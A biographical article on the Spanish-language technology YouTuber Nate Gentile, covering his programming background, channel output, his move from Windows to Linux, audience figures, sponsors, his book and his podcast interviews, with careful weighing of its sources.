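# Nate Gentile's career as a Spanish-language technology YouTuber

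## From software engineering to a technology channel

Nate Gentile is a software engineer and YouTuber who makes Spanish-language videos about computers and consumer technology. He is a Uruguayan who lives in Spain, according to the author note for his first book, Gentile (2025). His main channel, NateGentile7, had about 3.16 million subscribers in July 2026, according to *Nategentile7* (2026), a CreatorDB profile aimed at advertisers.

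The channel developed around PC hardware, such as processors, graphics cards and memory. In some videos, Gentile reviews products, often using benchmarks, which are standard tests of how fast a component runs. In others, he explains how a technology works or tells its history. He also covers modding, the hobby of altering a computer's case, cooling or parts for looks or performance.

### Work before YouTube

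Gentile worked as a programmer before he made videos, but little about those years is public. The fullest account is one sentence in the episode description for *Nate Gentile* (2026), a June 2026 interview on the Spanish podcast Tengo un Plan. According to that description, he worked at technology companies, on projects "vinculados a la Agencia Espacial Europea" (linked to the European Space Agency) and at studios such as Gameloft, which makes mobile games. He then gave up his programming career to create the channel.

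Another source gives some support for the Gameloft job. Gentile worked on *Minion Rush*, a running game based on the *Despicable Me* films, and on the racing game *Asphalt 8*, according to *10 best technology influencers in Spain in 2020*. The list doesn't mention Gameloft, but both are Gameloft games, so the two accounts are consistent, though they date from six years apart. The list is a weak source because it is unsigned and carelessly edited. For example, it gives one channel "more than 933 subscribers", presumably meaning 933,000. Gameloft released both games in 2013, three years before Gentile's YouTube account was created, but kept updating them for years, so the release date doesn't establish when he worked there.

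The space agency work is harder to assess because "linked to" could describe a job at the agency, a job at one of its contractors, or a small piece of software that ended up in a larger project. The phrase comes from promotional copy for the episode, and the claim remains unconfirmed elsewhere.

His publisher's author note and the 2026 podcast description call him a "software engineer", while The Wild Project, another Spanish podcast, introduced him in 2021 as an "ingeniero informático", or computer engineer. In Spain, "ingeniero informático" usually suggests a university degree in computing. None of these accounts says whether or where he studied, what his job titles were, or when he held them.

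### How the channel began

The account behind the channel was created on 7 July 2016, according to vidIQ's *Nate Gentile* (2025), a statistics page from a company that sells tools to YouTubers. *10 best technology influencers in Spain in 2020* also gives 2016 as the year he started on YouTube, but this adds little support because the year could come from the joining date YouTube shows publicly for every channel. Nothing on this channel is older than July 2016. It is still unclear when the first video went up or when uploads became regular, since an account can sit empty for months.

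It is also unclear when Gentile stopped programming for a living. According to Tengo un Plan, he left the profession to create the channel, which implies that he resigned before he started making videos. But that one-sentence account gives no year and may well leave out a period when he did both.

According to vidIQ, the channel had 527 public videos by 6 August 2025, with an average length of 25 minutes. That is roughly 220 hours of material, and an average of slightly more than one video a week since the account opened. Videos of this length leave room to assemble a computer on camera or go through the history of a company, which probably explains some of the channel's choice of topics.

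A second channel followed on 12 January 2021. It holds extracts from Gentile's live broadcasts on the streaming site Twitch and had 230 videos by August 2025, according to vidIQ's *Nate Live* (2025).

### What the channel makes

Gentile's own sorting of his work is the best guide to it. Under his video about moving to Linux, whose description Video Highlight's *Adiós Windows. Me paso a LINUX para SIEMPRE* reproduces, he links to ten series:

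- *Montaje PCs*, on putting a computer together from parts
- *PC Modding*
- *Videos de Hardware*
- *Portátiles*, on laptops
- guides to mechanical keyboards
- guides to gaming mice
- headphones for gaming
- *Divulgación Informática*, the explainers on computing
- *Retro PC*, on old machines
- *Nate Labs*, a title that doesn't reveal much about its contents

Half of the ten series cover hardware, laptops, keyboards, mice and headphones, which a viewer might be about to buy. This matches the channel's stated aims of entertaining, teaching and advising people on their next device. One series is for explainers, but the number of series is a poor measure of a channel's output because playlists can vary greatly in length.

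The list also omits smartphone comparisons, graphics card benchmarks, artificial intelligence and arguments over operating systems, all of which CreatorDB includes. CreatorDB describes a detailed video about an Apple laptop, the "Macbook Neo", and reports Gentile's view that Apple has done things the PC industry can't match. It also says he covers virtual reality headsets, but its evidence is that Pico 4 and Pico XR are among his most used hashtags. Hashtags show that he posted about these products but don't establish that he reviewed them.

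CreatorDB writes its descriptions partly with AI, so they are more reliable about the channel's general range than about any one video. It gives no upload dates for the videos it mentions, and no titles for the ones about phones or AI.

### The move from Windows to Linux

In "Adiós Windows. Me paso a LINUX para SIEMPRE" ("Goodbye Windows. I'm moving to Linux for good"), Gentile announces that he is changing his operating system, the software that runs a computer's hardware and that every other program depends on. He is leaving Microsoft's Windows for Linux, which is free and whose code anyone can read and change.

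Most of what follows comes from a machine-generated summary of one of Gentile's videos, produced by the service Video Highlight. The summary gets names wrong (the video's sponsor, Surfshark, becomes "Subshark"), so its details deserve some caution. It also gives no upload date. Gentile discusses Omarchy, software first released in mid-2025, and CreatorDB refers to the video in July 2026, so he must have published it between those dates.

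Gentile says Linux was his main operating system for much of his life. He began using it at 14 because he was curious about how computers worked below the level an ordinary user sees. Other users helped him, and he tried several distributions, including Red Hat and Slackware. Strictly, Linux is only the kernel, the core program that allocates the processor and memory. A distribution combines it with the other programs that make a computer usable, as a complete system that can be installed.

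He also used Apple's macOS for a time, then went back to Windows because he wanted to play games and needed Adobe's Premiere and Photoshop to edit video and images. Adobe makes neither program for Linux. He couldn't easily publish a 25-minute video every week without an editing program, so running the channel kept him on Windows, which he liked less and less.

Switching video editors removed much of that obstacle. Gentile had moved from Premiere to DaVinci Resolve, which he considered better and cheaper. Resolve has a free version, and he said the paid one required a one-time payment of about €250, whereas Adobe charges a subscription. Resolve also runs directly on Linux. Photoshop was harder to replace because his substitute, Affinity, has no Linux version, but he found that it works well through Wine, a program that lets Linux run Windows software. Adobe's own programs run badly through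 Wine. For other tools, he planned to drop subscriptions and run open-source replacements on his own servers.

Gentile admitted that none of this forced him to switch. He liked that Linux is lighter, easier to customise and, in his view, better for games, but a renewed interest in programming and AI, together with a podcast, prompted the move. The podcast's guest was David Heinemeier Hansson, the Danish programmer who created the web framework Ruby on Rails and had himself left macOS for Linux. Hansson wrote Omarchy, which automatically sets up a heavily personalised desktop on a bare installation of the Arch Linux distribution. Gentile installed both, enjoyed them, and decided to leave Windows altogether.

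The video then becomes an explainer in which Gentile compares the systems by the kind of user each is designed for. Windows has to suit everyone from a casual user to a professional studio, so it includes a very broad set of tools and hides its workings behind settings panels. With macOS, Apple decides how the computer should behave and gives up flexibility for ease of use. Arch users build the system themselves, piece by piece.

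The most technical part is about CachyOS, a variant of Arch that he planned to install. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions that a processor carries out. Processors in the x86 family, the kind in most PCs, can still run the instructions of much older models. A developer who wants one version of a program to run on every PC therefore compiles it to use only the older instructions, even on processors that support newer ones.

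Linux developers sort the instruction sets of modern x86 processors into four levels, v1 to v4. For example, a processor at v1 can add four pairs of 32-bit numbers with one instruction, while v3 includes instructions that add eight. A program that does a lot of this arithmetic, such as a video editor, may run faster if its developer compiles it for v3, but that version won't start on a processor that lacks the newer instructions.

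Gentile describes different ways around this. Gentoo, another distribution, compiles everything on the user's machine, which fits the software to the processor but makes installation slow. CachyOS compiles programs beforehand and keeps separate repositories for different processor families. Its installer detects the computer's processor and picks the matching repository. Some demanding programs, such as Premiere, already check the processor while they run and use newer instructions when available, so they benefit less from being compiled for a specific processor.

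The summary gives CachyOS a lead of 6 to 8 per cent in recent tests, but the sentence is garbled and names Arch, Intel's Clear Linux and Windows, so the lead could be over any of them. Gentile makes the more modest claim that programs may feel smoother under load even when a game's frame rate stays the same.

Gentile had not fully switched to Linux by the end of the video, despite the "para siempre" ("forever") in its title. He still planned to install CachyOS and Omarchy on his machines. According to CreatorDB, he later made a video on why Linux had become a realistic choice for games, but that does not establish whether the switch was permanent. The channel continued to cover Windows and macOS.

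### The team

"Nate Gentile" is the name of both a person and a group. The channel's description, as vidIQ reproduces it, begins "Nate Gentile es un equipo de apasionados" ("Nate Gentile is a team of enthusiasts"). The sentence lists their interests as technology, design, modding and hardware, and continues in the first person plural with "creamos contenido" ("we create content"). The description doesn't include the members' names, their roles or the size of the team, so it is unclear who films, edits, researches or writes.

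CreatorDB suggests that the team is one reason for the channel's steady output and high production quality. That is plausible, but its only evidence for the team is the same description. Gentile gives more concrete detail in the Linux video, where he mentions an office in which four computers already ran Linux before he switched his own, two as servers and two for recording.

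## Audience, sponsors, book and courses

### Audience size and growth

Gentile's main channel gained about 200,000 subscribers in the year to July 2026, or roughly 7 per cent. vidIQ recorded 2.96 million on 25 July 2025, and CreatorDB recorded 3.16 million on the same date a year later. YouTube rounds public counts of this size down to the nearest 10,000, so the true gain could be up to 10,000 higher or lower. CreatorDB's growth table lists a gain of only 30,000 for the year, but it lists the same gain for the last 90 days and is inconsistent with vidIQ's 2025 count.

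According to the author note in his book, Gentile has more than 2.5 million subscribers. That figure was probably already out of date in March 2025, the publication date listed by a US bookseller. The channel had 2.96 million subscribers by July 2025, so it would have had to gain over 100,000 a month from March, but it gained only about 10,000 in July. Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller, carries the same note word for word, so its listing is not a separate count.

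By 6 August 2025 the channel had 415 million views across 527 videos, or nearly 790,000 per video, according to vidIQ. It had about 2.9 million views in the previous 30 days, slightly less than one per subscriber. Some people watch several videos a month and some viewers never subscribe, so a large share of subscribers probably watched nothing in that period. Daily views ranged from about 249,000 on 14 July to 47,000 on 5 August.

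CreatorDB gives these figures for Gentile's three main platforms on 25 July 2026:

| Platform | Followers | Share of total | Engagement rate | Posts per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 3,160,000 | 73% | 5.1% | 1.6 |
| Instagram | 583,859 | 14% | 4.1% | 2.3 |
| TikTok | 577,600 | 13% | 8.0% | 0.7 |

Gentile's follower counts add up to 4.3 million, but anyone who follows him on both YouTube and Instagram is counted twice. If every Instagram and TikTok follower also subscribed on YouTube, his audience would be 3.16 million accounts, so the real number is somewhere between the two.

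An engagement rate measures reactions such as likes and comments as a share of either views or followers. CreatorDB compares Gentile's 5.1 per cent with a median of 1.5 per cent for his category, but doesn't specify in his profile which kind of rate this is. A share of followers seems implausible, because it would mean about 160,000 reactions to each video. The whole channel, including old videos, would get only about 420,000 views for each new upload at the viewing levels of summer 2025 and 1.6 uploads a week. The rate more likely means about five reactions per 100 views.

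CreatorDB describes the audience as heavily male and concentrated between ages 18 and 34, with viewers in Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Chile. That description comes from the profile's partly AI-written text, and only paying customers can see the percentages.

### Whether he is the biggest in Spanish

Tengo un Plan introduced Gentile in June 2026 as "el mayor divulgador de tecnología e informática en habla hispana" (the biggest populariser of technology and computing in the Spanish-speaking world). Subscriber counts offer a partial test of whether he is the biggest, but "mayor" can also mean "greatest", which is a matter of opinion.

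The claim is probably wrong for technology as a whole. *10 best technology influencers in Spain in 2020* lists Topes de Gama, a technology news channel, with over 4.5 million subscribers and ProAndroid, which reviews electronic devices, with over 3.3 million. Both figures are higher than Gentile's in 2026. To fall behind him, Topes de Gama would have had to lose more than 1.3 million subscribers since 2020, but ProAndroid only about 140,000, so the ProAndroid comparison is much weaker. The list is also old and unreliable, so current counts for both channels are needed to settle the matter.

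The claim is more plausible for computing alone. Two other channels on the list, SFDX Show and Dante GTX, concentrate on PC hardware. SFDX Show presumably had about 933,000 subscribers in 2020, and Gentile now has well over that number. The list gives no count for Dante GTX. But the list covers only creators from Spain, and a computing channel in Mexico or Argentina could be larger than his.

Gentile's publisher, Penguin Random House, calls him the most famous computing populariser in "Hispanoamérica", the Spanish-speaking countries of the Americas, which leaves out the country where he lives. The blurb for the audiobook of his *Entiende la tecnología* instead calls him the most famous "en español" (in Spanish). Both blurbs are there to sell a book, and neither offers any evidence. In 2021, The Wild Project made a claim that is easier to defend, crediting him with one of the biggest technology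 channels on YouTube.

### Advertising and sponsors

YouTube gives eligible channels a share of the revenue from advertisements on their videos. Gentile's income from this is not public. vidIQ publishes daily estimates, but it calculates them by multiplying views by a standard rate of about $1.74 to $5.21 per thousand. On 18 July 2025, the channel's recorded total fell by 225,000 views, presumably because of a correction, and vidIQ estimated that he earned nothing. The next day the total rose by 381,000 and the estimate rose too. These estimates don't show what he actually earns, and they exclude money that companies pay him directly.

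Companies do pay the channel for sponsored videos. CreatorDB names five sponsors:

- Nvidia, which designs graphics chips
- ROG, the gaming brand of the computer maker ASUS
- AORUS, the gaming brand of its competitor Gigabyte
- Ugreen, which makes chargers and other accessories
- Surfshark, which sells a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address from the websites they visit

Surfshark has the strongest evidence, since the summary of Gentile's Linux video also names it as the sponsor. The other four names come only from CreatorDB's AI-assisted text. CreatorDB also treats hashtags about GTC, Nvidia's technology conference, as a sign of a longer relationship, but someone can use a conference hashtag without a deal with the organiser.

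CreatorDB separately lists five sponsored YouTube videos between December 2025 and May 2026, without naming the companies. At 1.6 uploads a week, the channel would have published about 40 videos in those six months, so roughly one in eight was sponsored, or more if CreatorDB missed some.

How much a sponsorship matters to viewers depends on the sponsor and the video's subject. Surfshark has little to gain from whether Gentile prefers Windows or Linux. Nvidia, ASUS and Gigabyte, however, sell products to the people who watch PC hardware reviews, so a reviewer who depends on these companies has a reason to avoid upsetting them. This doesn't show that Gentile has changed a verdict for a sponsor.

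Benchmarks offer some protection against sponsor influence, because other reviewers can run the same tests and would notice a false result. But a reviewer can report every number correctly and still favour a company by picking games that suit its cards, comparing them with weak competitors or not reviewing a bad product. Anyone about to spend several hundred euros on a graphics card would benefit from also checking a reviewer with different sponsors. CreatorDB doesn't record how Gentile labels sponsored videos or whether sponsors see them before publication.

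### Affiliate links

Tengo un Plan's Amazon link to Gentile's book carries the affiliate code "nategentile-21". Shops use such codes to identify who referred a customer and pay that person a commission, so Gentile appears to earn money on copies bought through the link, on top of anything his publisher pays him.

That is the only affiliate link supported by clear evidence, though such links are common on channels that recommend products. They create a different incentive from sponsorship. A shop that sells every brand of graphics card may pay a commission whichever card the viewer buys, so the reviewer has less reason to favour one manufacturer but earns nothing by advising viewers to keep their old card.

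### The book

Gentile's first book, *Entiende la tecnología* ("Understand technology"), is a 256-page paperback from Ediciones B, part of Penguin Random House's Spanish-language group. According to its subtitle, it ranges from the fall of the file-sharing site Megaupload to the secrets of AI.

The date of 18 March 2025 comes from a US bookseller and may not be the original release date. The bookseller's copy has an ISBN with Spain's prefix, so it is the Spanish edition, which could have reached shops in Spain earlier. An earlier release would also help to explain the old subscriber count in the author note.

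The book is closer to Gentile's explainers than to his product reviews. Penguin Random House presents it through a series of questions:

- How difficult is computing really?
- What happened to Megaupload, which US authorities shut down in 2012?
- What happened in the darkest period of Steve Jobs's life?
- What was the largest cyberattack in history?
- Where did AI come from, and where is it leading?

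Most of these are stories about companies, people and crimes, and readers can follow them without knowing how to program. The bookseller lists the book under AI, computer science, and online safety and privacy.

In the blurb, Gentile writes that he was obsessed with superpowers and technology as a child, and that he now sees understanding technology as a superpower. His examples include talking to someone thousands of kilometres away, predicting the weather and curing serious diseases. This subject is broader than the channel's usual coverage of personal computers and consumer devices.

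There is also an unabridged audiobook, which lasts 10 hours and 45 minutes. Carlos Calvo reads it, rather than Gentile himself.

### The AI course

Gentile also promotes a ten-week course called "Crea tu Proyecto con IA" ("Create your project with AI"), according to CreatorDB. It is for people with no experience who want to build a working project that uses AI, and he advertises it on Instagram and elsewhere.

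CreatorDB describes the course as part of a move from sponsored reviews into education. That may be right, but its account doesn't establish that the course is his. He could own it, teach it for another company, or receive a fee or commission for advertising it. The organiser, price, weekly programme and definition of a working project are unclear. These details would matter to prospective students, particularly beginners who can't easily judge how much of the work an AI tool is doing.

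The course is easy to confuse with a free AI class that Tengo un Plan advertised alongside its interview with Gentile. The class ran from 29 June to 2 July 2026, and nothing in the advertisement connects it with Gentile. The advertisement's link goes to a company called Learning Heroes and includes what looks like an affiliate code made from the podcast's initials, so the podcast was probably earning a commission.

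### Podcast appearances

Two long interviews, almost five years apart, show Gentile as more than a product reviewer. On 18 November 2021 he appeared in episode 95 of The Wild Project, hosted by Jordi Wild. One of the main subjects was the microchip shortage, which many viewers noticed most through the lack of PlayStation 5 consoles in shops. They also planned to discuss dangerous hackers, how a quantum computer works and Bill Gates's contentious early career. The only ordinary buying advice they planned was on which PC offered the best value.

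AI had become a leading subject by the time of Gentile's Tengo un Plan interview, published on 15 June 2026. The chapter times show that roughly the first 36 minutes of the two-and-a-half-hour interview are almost entirely about AI. Gentile discusses whether it is overhyped, what people use it for and which five AI systems he considers best. He also covers AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), whether people can trust AI with financial decisions, and the danger AI poses to human intelligence.

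The discussion of Apple lasts about another 35 minutes and covers its absence from AI, its failed products and the chips it designs for its computers. The episode's title is about China, but the discussion of Huawei and Chinese technology is shorter, at around 19 minutes. Gentile then discusses Nothing, a London phone maker, and the business of PlayStation, Xbox and Nintendo. Later chapters cover his desk equipment, how he organises his work and whether he has ever burned out on technology.

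Tengo un Plan's introduction says Forbes has recognised him among Spain's best influencers, but gives neither a year nor a category, so the listing remains unconfirmed. It also calls him an entrepreneur who develops technology products, without naming a company or a product.

### Activity in 2026

Gentile was still publishing regularly in July 2026. When CreatorDB updated his profile on 25 July, his latest YouTube video was three days old and his latest TikTok post was eight days old. His latest confirmed activity was an Instagram post on about 24 July.
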